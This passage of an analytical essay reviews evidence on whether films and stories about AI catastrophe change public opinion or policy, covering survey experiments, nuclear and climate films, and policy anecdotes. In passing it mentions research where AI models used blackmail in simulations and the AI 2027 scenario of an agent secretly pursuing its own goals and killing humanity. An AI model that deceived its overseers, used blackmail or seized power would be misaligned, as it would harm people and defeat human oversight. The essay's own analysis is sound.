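The experiment randomized the order of the questions, but not who had seen the films. It shows that reminding heavy viewers of films changed their answers, but not that years of viewing had made them responsive to the reminder. Heavy viewers may be younger, or may have thought more about military technology, and either could explain why they reacted when others did not. They were also more opposed to the weapons in general, but this is only a correlation in the survey.

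Findings about a subgroup are also less reliable, because the groups are smaller and researchers can divide a sample in many ways. If a fifth of these Americans counted as heavy viewers, about 100 of them would have answered in each order, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger among them.

Young and Carpenter think there was no overall effect because people oppose the weapons for reasons unrelated to science fiction, which few of their respondents mentioned when explaining their fears. But films may have shaped people's views long before the survey. If someone already pictures a Terminator on hearing "autonomous weapons", the words "killer robots" would have no further effect.

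### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closer to testing frightening films. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans that also asked how often people watched science fiction. Some respondents saw pictures of Ultron, the murderous AI in one of Marvel's *Avengers* films, and a Terminator robot with the Skynet logo. Others saw real household robots, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, or no picture.

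The researchers also varied the text. One version had a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, another had a sentence about dangers that "could spell the end of humanity", a third had both, and a fourth had neither. Each of the 16 combinations of text and pictures went to a different group, and all the groups then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI.

The pictures alone had no significant effect. People who read the optimistic sentence supported AI 0.17 standard deviations more than those who read the alarming one. Neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence, so a bare mention of the end of humanity did not measurably reduce support for AI.

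Pictures did matter in combination with text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the alarming sentence and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the optimistic one. The difference is about half a standard deviation, but the real effect is probably well below that, because these are the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest averages about 0.3 points apart. The statistical test for combinations allows for this and was still significant, and the extremes fell where one would expect if matching words and pictures reinforce each other.

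This fits the suggestion that old films make a warning easier to picture but don't cause alarm by themselves. But a logo and a few stills have no plot, and viewers have no time to become absorbed in them. People who had never seen the films may not have recognised the machines.

### Articles and talks about the danger

Non-fiction provides a comparison with stories, because researchers have tested longer warnings about AI on larger groups. Most of the evidence suggests that plain accounts of the dangers change people's views, at least for a few minutes, so a film would not have to succeed where direct argument failed.

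An early experiment, reported in *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), gave 176 students one of four versions of a newspaper article about software that recognises emotions. The negative version did not make students more worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. This is unsurprising, because the article was about insurers and employers spying on people's moods. When asked what AI brought to mind, many students wrote about machines taking over, whichever version they had read, and some used phrases such as "Robot monsters".

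In a much larger survey experiment in May 2024, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, or read only a short definition. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the benefit article raised it by 0.24. Once again, a message changed attitudes to a subject more than support for a policy. The risk article raised support for government regulation by 0.21 points, and the benefit article did not change it significantly.

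The experiment's weakness is how it removed inattentive readers. Anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article was dropped from the survey, but the comparison group, which received only the definition, faced no such test. This left 877 people in the risk group, 829 in the benefit group and 1,330 in the comparison group. Patient readers may differ from other people in their views on AI, so the removals may have made the groups less alike than they were after random assignment. Comparing the two article groups is safer because the same rule applied to both.

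*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports smaller changes in Germany. In the first experiment, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Presenting this as progress instead of a risk increased trust in AI. In the second, 868 people read about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot. The framing affected their opinions of the chatbot only indirectly, through fear. The estimate of this indirect effect depends on the same kind of unproven step as the estimate for *Robot and Frank*.

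In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example as "thinking", affects readers' views. They found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet containing extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and research in which AI models used blackmail in simulations.

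After reading this packet, people saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell slightly, so Hou and colleagues treat that result as inconclusive. But they had asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. For example, they asked beforehand whether AI can influence people's opinions, and afterwards whether people might become unable to turn advanced systems off.

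The other 718 participants, who read neutral packets, answered the same two sets of questions. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes most of the problem.

| Average change on a five-step scale | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Agreement that people may lose control | −0.14 | −0.54 | +0.40 |

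On this comparison, the Doomsday packet made people more worried about losing control, by 0.40 points, which is far more than chance would be likely to produce. But half of the neutral packets were about shopping and film recommendations, which may have made AI seem especially harmless. Compared with the two neutral packets on language models, the difference is only about 0.2 points and much less certain. Everyone had to pass a reading test and answered right after reading, so the results are for attentive people at the moment when a warning should be most effective.

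Live argument may change opinions too. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer of 89 people rose from 50% to 70%.

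The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. The median can therefore only jump from one midpoint to the next, and a few people changing their answers can be enough to move it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

The study had no comparison group. This matters less over an hour than it would over a month, since little else could have changed people's minds in that time, and random wavering would not lead 29 people to raise their estimates and only 6 to lower them. Social pressure is a more serious concern. The audience had just heard a speaker argue for a high number, and though the poll was anonymous, some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the study's two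 authors.

The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the typical estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the analysis. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. If this pattern holds generally, a film would most influence people who had never considered the danger, and such people are now hard to find.

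### A film about AI extinction

A brief search found no randomised experiment in which people watched a film about AI wiping out humanity, though one may exist. The closest published work it found used other materials, such as the news headlines about AI catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's 2025 experiments.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, directly compared a vivid scenario with other kinds of warning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of four texts: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an older essay on the dangers of technology, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. About 28 people read each text, the same as in the *Robot and Frank* experiment,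 so the survey could reliably detect only very large differences. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part.

The same formula makes it possible to compare the experiments' sensitivity.

| What researchers compared | People in each group | Smallest effect reliably detectable (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Story or leaflet before meeting a robot (Mara and Appel) | about 25 | 0.8 |
| *Robot and Frank* or another film (Appel and colleagues) | 29 and 27 | 0.76 |
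| Vivid scenario or *Wired* article (Field) | about 28 | 0.76 |
| Article with or without warnings (Obozintsev) | about 88 | 0.42 |
| Doomsday or neutral packets (Hou and colleagues) | 97 and 718 | 0.30 |
| Film questions before or after questions on weapons | about 500 | 0.18 |
| Film villains or no picture (Bingaman and colleagues) | 548 and 461 | 0.18 |
| Article on AI's risks or a definition only, May 2024 | 877 and 1,330 | 0.12 |

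Only experiments without stories were sensitive enough to detect a typical effect, and those with real stories were the least sensitive. One reason is probably that a film takes two hours to watch, whereas anyone can quickly read a sentence or look at a logo in an online survey.

An experiment with an extinction film would need about 175 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD. It would need about 1,300 per group if the true effect were only 0.11 SD, the average in field experiments on films and programmes about other subjects. The comparison film would have to be equally tense, because any frightening film might make disasters in general seem more likely for an hour or two. The researchers would also have to question participants again some weeks later, as Appel and colleagues did, to find out whether the fear had lasted.

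## What did films about nuclear war and climate change do to opinion?

Researchers have studied the audiences of films about nuclear war and climate change since the 1980s, but there may be no experiments on a film about AI extinction. The nuclear and climate films reached millions of people who had chosen to watch them, and they are the best available guide to how a successful film about an AI catastrophe might affect opinion.

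### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a Soviet nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. More than 80 million Americans watched, over a third of the population. Many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. To test this, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. They described the results as "unexpected" in their subtitle, and press reports of polls on government policy also gave the impression that the film had changed little.

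Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls had asked about the wrong things. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, had less desire to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak describe this reaction as depressive. Yet people were also more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

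Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity and controversy around the film. That is plausible, but other events could have contributed. For example, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles three days after the broadcast. The same-evening telephone surveys largely avoid this problem, but they could not detect changes that took days of discussion to develop.

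### Reagan's diary

President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before its broadcast. Military History Now's article *The Day After* (2023) connects the screening with "Reagan's Reversal", his turn towards better relations with the Soviet Union, and credits the film with making the world safer for a time.

Reagan's diary supports only part of this. He wrote that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". But in the same entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, he also wrote that the United States must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and to see that there is never a nuclear war. He already held both views. In March 1983 he had proposed a missile defence system that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

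Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but weak evidence that it changed his policy. That autumn he also had a briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and intelligence reports suggested that a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders. His treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev abolishing medium-range missiles came four years later, after a change of leadership in Moscow. The film may have made Reagan more receptive to these later events, but the diary doesn't show how much difference it made.

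### More worry, less belief

Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) dramatized climate change roughly as *The Day After* had dramatized nuclear war. In the film, global warming shuts down a North Atlantic current, a tidal wave hits Manhattan, and within days a new ice age covers the northern hemisphere.

Four studies measured the effects of the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Leiserowitz's essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, uses his own surveys to compare Americans who saw the film with Americans who did not. PIPA's *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation* (2004) reports a poll of 753 Americans about two weeks after the release. In *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, before and after they watched the film. In *Double Impact* (2004), Reusswig, Schwarzkopf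 and Pohlenz did the same with 1,118 people in six German cities.

| Study | Comparison | Concern or fear | Belief in climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz, United States | Viewers and non-viewers | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of others | Viewers more convinced that it is real |
| PIPA, United States | Viewers and non-viewers | No significant effect on attitudes | No significant effect on attitudes |
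| Lowe and colleagues, Britain | Before and after | Rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Perceived likelihood fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 |
| Reusswig and colleagues, Germany | Before and after | No change in fear | "Very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% |

The two American results conflict less than they seem to, because PIPA could easily have missed an effect of the size that Leiserowitz found. If concern follows a normal distribution, Leiserowitz's gap between 72% and 83% is about 0.37 SD. Leiserowitz estimates that a tenth of the population saw the film, which would be about 75 people in PIPA's sample. A comparison of 75 viewers with the other 678 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.34 SD or more. PIPA probably had fewer than 75 viewers because it polled so early, which would make an effect harder to detect.

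In Norwich, concern about climate change rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, although 61% of viewers did not change their rating. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, while concern about poverty, AIDS and terrorism did not change significantly. The film seems to have made people uneasy about the environment in general.

The fall in perceived likelihood surprised the German researchers, who had expected a rise. Most of the change came from people who moved from "very probable" to "rather probable". The share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers had expected slow warming in distant places, but the film showed them sudden cold in New York. When the questionnaire then asked about "climate change", some viewers may have judged the film's version. One man in a Norwich discussion group made much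 the same point when he asked how anyone could freeze the world in a day.

Films about AI could have the same effect. Someone who thinks of AI risk as a gradual loss of control over software might watch a film about robot armies and come out more anxious but rate the danger lower, because the film has replaced a plausible picture with an implausible one.

### Who chooses to watch

Questioning the same people before and after a film avoids having to compare viewers with non-viewers, but the results apply only to people who chose to see it and agreed to answer. In Norwich, 5% said they had come because they were interested in climate change or environmental films, while in Germany 36% gave the climate as a reason. Recruitment methods may explain part of this gap. The German interviewers invited filmgoers to take part in a survey about climate, while the Norwich interviewers avoided looking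 like environmentalists and did not mention that some of them worked at a climate research centre.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers again raises the problem of self-selection. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz's original article on the American surveys, reports that they oversampled viewers. This made the average for viewers more precise but did not make viewers more like non-viewers. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but others may have remained.

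A recent study of Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023) shows how hard it is to remove differences between people who see a film and people who don't. It surveyed about 1,000 Italians before the film's release and 1,095 afterwards, of whom 214 had seen it. Viewers were younger than people who did not plan to see it (38 on average, compared with 47) and more often highly educated (51%, compared with 27%). After weighting and matching to make the groups comparable, the researchers found that viewers were more supportive of arms control negotiations, by 4–8% on a seven-point scale. The groups did not differ consistently in their views on using nuclear weapons, acquiring them, or removing the American ones stationed in Italy.

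Even the result on arms control is uncertain. Only 51 of 90 versions of the analysis comparing changes over time gave a significant effect. The researchers also compared people who planned to see the film with people who did not. Neither group had seen it, so their adjusted answers should have matched, but on arms control they differed significantly in about 35% of the analyses. Either the adjustments failed to make the groups alike, or the publicity affected one group more than the other.

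Studies of *Don't Look Up* (2021) seem to contradict each other for similar reasons. In this satire on climate politics, astronomers fail to interest the president and the media in a comet that will destroy the Earth. Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, surveyed 2,045 Americans in spring 2022. Viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film had stronger pro-environmental attitudes, among both Republicans and Democrats. Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, report that watching it made Republicans 15% less supportive of immediate government action on climate, while independents became 9% more supportive and Democrats 1% more.

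Both patterns could be true. A Republican who already worries about the climate may find the film gripping, while one who doesn't may find it insulting and stop paying attention. We could then infer little about the average Republican viewer from Merry and Payne's finding about absorbed viewers. Both results are only survey associations, but a possible backlash matters for AI now that concern about AI has risen among liberals and not among conservatives. A film that mocked one party's politicians for ignoring AI risk might widen that gap.

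### What remains after a month

Experiments with climate fiction avoid the problem of self-selection. For *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues had Americans read one of two stories about climate change or an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace. One climate story, Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", takes place in a future American West short of water. The other, Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", is a realistic story set in the present.

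Both climate stories had similar effects. Readers became more worried that climate change would harm them and future generations, and more likely to expect it to cause droughts, poverty and refugees. Lit Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* describes the effects as "small to medium in size", or roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations (SD). That would be large for a message about climate change. In a meta-analysis of 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants, Rode, Dent and colleagues found an average effect on attitudes of only 0.08 SD.

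The choice of readers may partly explain the difference. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate* reports that the experiment included only people whom researchers classify as "Concerned" or "Cautious" about global warming. People who are already alarmed can't become much more worried, and those who dismiss the problem may resist any story about it, so a sample of the whole public would probably have shown a smaller effect.

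A month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant, though they may not have disappeared completely. Even if all 1,671 participants had answered again, the study could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.17 SD or more with three equal groups. An effect that began at 0.3 SD and shrank by half would probably have been missed.

The effects of television may last slightly longer. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports an experiment with 1,014 participants, some of whom watched an episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary* about climate change. The episode shifted several beliefs and attitudes. These shifts tended to shrink, but many were still detectable seven to ten days later. *Small Screen, Big Impact*, a study of the same series by Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues for the environmental organisation Rare, found that many changes lasted two weeks. Neither study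 followed viewers for a month, so the results are compatible with those for the short stories.

Knowledge seems to last longer than concern. In a randomised trial in Indonesia, viewers of an environmental entertainment programme learned about deforestation and still knew more in the long term, but their increased support for climate policies faded. The students who saw *Robot and Frank* likewise kept their clearer idea of care robots for two weeks. The German follow-up of *The Day After Tomorrow* may be another example. Of 99 people who answered all three times, 48 thought climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it, and 33 about four weeks later. Their doubts had hardly faded, and seem to have come from a new idea of what climate change might involve.

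If this pattern holds for films about AI, viewers' fear would fade within weeks, but they would remember the film's picture of how a catastrophe happens. The accuracy of that picture would then matter more than how frightening the film was.

### From worry to action

Films raise concern more easily than they prompt action. After watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, 44% of the Norwich viewers said they would try to do more about climate change, and fewer than 5% saw no point in doing anything. But only 3% planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government. Lowe and colleagues met 11 of the viewers a month later and found that their sense of urgency had weakened. One had begun to recycle more, while another wanted to act but "didn't quite know what" they could do.

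Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* offered no advice on preventing climate change, but it did not make German viewers fatalistic. The share who thought humanity could still hold climate change back, at least partly, rose from 45% to 55%. *The Day After*, by contrast, left people feeling less able to prevent nuclear war. The films' endings may partly explain the difference, though the two studies also differed in many other ways. Emmerich's hero rescues his son and the American government admits its mistakes, while *The Day After* ends with people dying.

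Experiments confirm that behaviour is harder to change. For *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024), researchers assigned 1,085 British adults to read scientific information about climate change, to read an unrelated story, or to read, hear or watch a story about someone who acts to protect the environment. The scientific text produced more support for climate policies and stronger intentions to act than the written story did. But the video was the most effective format for raising donations to environmental charities. The scientific text made readers sad and guilty, while the video made viewers happier and more hopeful.

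An experiment with 13,544 Americans tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations, even though a donation in an experiment costs very little. A campaigner who wants a film about AI to produce letters to legislators therefore cannot assume that a frightened audience will write them.

### The news around a film

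Few films reach enough people to change national opinion through their viewers alone. If *The Day After Tomorrow* reached a tenth of Americans and caused the whole 11-point gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it raised national concern by only 1.1 percentage points.

News coverage reaches people who never see the film. Big Think argues that much of such films' influence comes this way, because they draw attention to a subject when nothing else has put it in the news. Reusswig and colleagues cite a count in which *The Day After Tomorrow* received more American media coverage than the main international scientific report on climate change had in 2001. Traffic to websites about global warming rose from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it, so many visitors had not yet seen the film. Two scientific institutes that waited until the release date to open their sites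 missed the first week of this interest.

Media coverage of a film does not always push people towards the film's view. In another study of *The Day After*, students who had not seen the film became more favourable to nuclear warfare over the period, while viewers did not. Coverage includes the film's critics, and people who hear only the debate about a film miss the scenes that make it frightening.

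The effect of a film's publicity is also difficult to find in national polls. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose by ten points between 2004 and 2006, and by another five, to 41%, by March 2007. Hurricane Katrina struck during the first period, and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out during the second. But Gallup had seen a similar rise between 1997 and 2000, when the Kyoto climate treaty was in the news. The share reached 40% in 2000 and then fell.

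### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Viewers of *The Day After* already knew that nuclear weapons worked. The United States had destroyed two cities with them in 1945, and governments had tested hundreds more since, so the film could concentrate on making a known danger vivid. A film about AI catastrophe has to convince doubters that a machine could become powerful enough to cause one and act against people. Experiments suggest that stories are less effective at changing beliefs of this kind than at changing attitudes. But about half of Americans told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. For them, a film might work more as *The Day After* did, by making them think about a danger they already partly believed in.

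People disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so news coverage of a film about it would probably include experts who think the whole scenario absurd. In 1983, by contrast, Americans argued about whether deterrence or disarmament would better prevent a nuclear war, but both sides agreed that such a war would be terrible. Climate change in 2004 is a closer parallel, since scientists publicly criticised Emmerich's film for exaggerating, and Norwich viewers complained that they could not tell the science from the fiction.

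Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is something people use every day. Someone whose chatbot is helpful but sometimes foolish may find a film's superintelligence ridiculous, while someone who has watched the same chatbot improve quickly may find the film more convincing. Studies of nuclear films cannot show which reaction would be more common, because their audiences had no such experience of the weapons.

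People also lose more when the thing being restricted is something they use every day. Banning a missile would have taken nothing away from most households, whereas limits on AI might remove a tool that people depend on at work. Climate change is again the better comparison. One Norwich viewer said the film had made him more aware of the problem and that he could perhaps stop driving, "but I like my car".

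*The Day After* showed most of its audience something they had rarely seen on television, and much of the country watched it on the same evening. A film can still attract a huge audience quickly. Marshall and Lu report that people streamed *Don't Look Up* for 150 million hours in a single week, enough for about 65 million complete viewings worldwide. But most viewers of a new film about a machine uprising would already be familiar with that kind of story.

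## Have stories changed AI policy, including stories written to do so?

A story can affect policy without a large audience if a president sees it. Crediting the story with a policy requires evidence that an official saw or read it, that it changed what the official did, and that the policy would not have come anyway. It is usually easy to establish that the official saw it, but judging what would have happened otherwise is harder and more subjective. People who repeat these anecdotes often leave that question out.

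Famous cases also make the effect look more common than it is, because people don't talk about the stories that changed nothing. Ronald Reagan watched hundreds of films at Camp David, but historians connect only a few of them, such as *The Day After*, with anything he did in office.

### *WarGames* and computer security

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager searching for unreleased video games accidentally dials into a military computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer controls America's nuclear missiles and does not distinguish the game from a real war. It stops trying to launch them only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games can't be won.

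Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that set a national policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading part in it.

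The evidence that the film started this process is fairly good. Reagan's question was specific, an official looked into it, and Lou Cannon's biography of Reagan also describes him retelling the plot. But a lot happened in the fifteen months between the question and the directive. In the summer of 1983 the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and Congress held hearings.

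Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had worried about the problem for years. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that outsiders could get into shared government computers, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. Ware also advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*, and through the film his warning reached a president he had not reached himself. Without the film, the government would probably have adopted a similar policy within a few years. *WarGames* may have brought it forward, which is a smaller effect than the anecdote implies. Part of the policy lasted only until 1987, when Congress, which distrusted the NSA's role, gave responsibility for most civilian government computers to another agency.

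The directive dealt with intruders but not with the film's other danger, a machine that can launch missiles by itself. Officials already had people working on computer security, so they knew how to act on the president's sudden interest in it. No comparable office existed to handle questions about machines taking control.

### A president watches *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023, according to his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched it with him. The film opens with an AI program called the Entity tricking a Russian submarine into sinking itself, and in the sequel the Entity seizes nuclear arsenals. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

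Reed's remark appeared on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Many people have since repeated the anecdote as if the film had led to the order.

Reed did not go that far, since his wording implies that Biden was already worried. In the same interview, Reed said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Those demonstrations relate more closely to the order, which also called for ways to label AI-generated content.

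The dates also weaken the case that the film led to Biden's executive order. His administration published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022 and met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Nine days later, seven companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which announced that it was already developing an executive order. Biden would almost certainly have signed a similar order without seeing the film. Even the claim that it increased his concern depends on one aide, who was promoting the order to journalists at the time. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

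### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) to support a treaty against autonomous weapons, whereas studios had made the films that Reagan and Biden watched to entertain. The institute released it as United Nations talks on the subject opened in Geneva. In the film, an executive shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face, and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. Stuart Russell, who helped to make the film, appears at the end to warn that the technology is within reach. The film depicts misuse rather than misalignment, since the drones do what their owners want.

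Millions of people watched the film online, and campaigners showed it to diplomats at the talks. Experts also argued about it publicly. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected that the film left out defences as simple as netting, and that governments had no plans to mass-produce such drones for killing civilians. Russell and his colleagues replied that defences would not protect ordinary people, and that a treaty should come before mass production.

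The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had begun in 2013, and governments had been discussing the weapons at the UN since 2014. By the campaign's count, 19 countries supported a ban in December 2016, 22 in November 2017, 28 a year later, and 30 by the end of 2019. The faster rise in 2018 may not be an effect of the film, because governments tend to announce such positions at formal talks, and the UN's group of experts met twice that year and only once in 2017.

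The countries that mattered most did not change their positions. The United States and Russia, for example, continued to oppose a binding treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, but governments had still not agreed on a treaty. There is good evidence that *Slaughterbots* attracted attention, but little that it changed any government's position. Its effect on the public is also uncertain. Young and Carpenter found that the words "killer robots" made no measurable difference to most Americans' views of the weapons.

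### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a forecast of the next few years written as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research until one of them, Agent-4, secretly pursues its own goals. A committee must decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and returns to systems that people can monitor, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

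Vice President JD Vance is the best-known official to say he had read Kokotajlo's paper. He said so in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who asked whether the United States could pause development if AI became too dangerous. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

Vance's own statement is better evidence of contact with a story than any that exists for Biden. But nothing suggests that the scenario changed his policy. Vance had already argued in a Paris speech in February, before *AI 2027* came out, that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Two months after the interview, the administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but the White House had been preparing it since January, and officials had heard similar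 proposals from many researchers and companies.

*AI 2027* also gives readers a reason to conclude the opposite of what its bad ending suggests. A Chinese theft of OpenBrain's model drives much of the plot. Readers who fear misalignment most will want both countries to slow down, but those who fear China most may decide that America should hurry. Readers could accept the whole scenario and still disagree about what to do, just as participants in the As-If Machine experiments felt closer to a problem without always changing their minds about policy.

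A record of officials' positions before and after they read a scenario like this would be more informative than a list of who read it. Such records rarely exist, because officials do not state their views on a fixed scale. Officials who choose to read a long scenario about AI catastrophe are also probably already interested in the subject.

### Paying for different stories

People who warn about AI have often found existing fiction a hindrance. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that in the early days every article about the institute's work on AI had a Terminator in it. The institute has since paid for stories it chose, some meant to make people afraid of more realistic dangers and others to give them something to hope for.

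The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* contest offered five $10,000 prizes for works that explained what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. Entries could be in any medium, including videos, games, graphic novels and fiction, and the institute hoped to reach people new to these ideas. The reading list included sceptics as well as believers so that entrants could answer objections their audience might have.

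The judges gave most weight to how effectively a work conveyed the risks to its intended audience, followed by scientific accuracy and how easily it could spread. The institute suggested that entrants research their audience and test a prototype, but did not ask them to measure a work's effect, so the judges had to estimate effectiveness from the entries themselves. The institute also assumed that an unrealistic work would be unlikely to make people take the danger seriously. That is plausible, but the experiments on false information in realistic and unrealistic stories have had conflicting results on whether realism matters.

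The contest's best-known winner is Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024). A group of television writers has to make a superintelligence the villain of their next series, and a newcomer who knows about machine learning keeps explaining why their ideas do not work. The machine need not be evil, and the heroes cannot simply outfight it. Shepherd makes comedy out of how little room a realistic superintelligence leaves for a battle.

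Shepherd reports in *Development time for next film project* that the film has had 1.2 million views on YouTube. One prize of $10,000 comes to less than a cent per view, although the prize was not the film's budget. That could be good value even if the film changes very few minds. But a view may last only a few seconds, and many viewers may have found the film because they already worried about AI. Shepherd discussed getting feedback on the film in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Such feedback can improve a script, but it cannot show how the finished film affects strangers.

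Shepherd has since finished another short film, *Seat at the Table*, with money from the institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, and in 2026 was seeking money to develop a third project. She posted the request on the website Manifund, where an experimental AI rating described her as a proven communicator, citing the contest win and the number of views. Funders who have no measure of a film's effect can easily start using audience size instead.

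The institute also works with writers on hopeful futures. In its Worldbuilding Competition, teams imagined societies in which AI had turned out well, including one where a central AI distributes goods fairly. It also supported the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022, with Hollywood, Health & Society, which advises screenwriters. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally until a murder disturbs the residents. Javorsky's team was also preparing detailed maps of possible futures for artists to turn into stories, and a free course on worldbuilding.

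Someone who watched *Writing Doom* and then a Blue Sky script might feel no more or less afraid than before, but understand better what could go wrong and what could go right. Asking viewers only about their fear would miss this. Each project needs a test that fits its purpose. For a hopeful script, the test could be whether viewers can describe a future they would want and a policy that would help bring it about.

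Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination had a similar aim when it launched AI Policy Futures with the Open Technology Institute, a policy group in Washington. The centre argued that people busy "looking over our shoulders for killer robots" are not working out which outcomes they want. The project brought science fiction writers and policy researchers together, and the online magazine *Slate* published some of the stories. There is no public evidence that any of the stories changed a policy, or that anyone tried to find out.

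### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants

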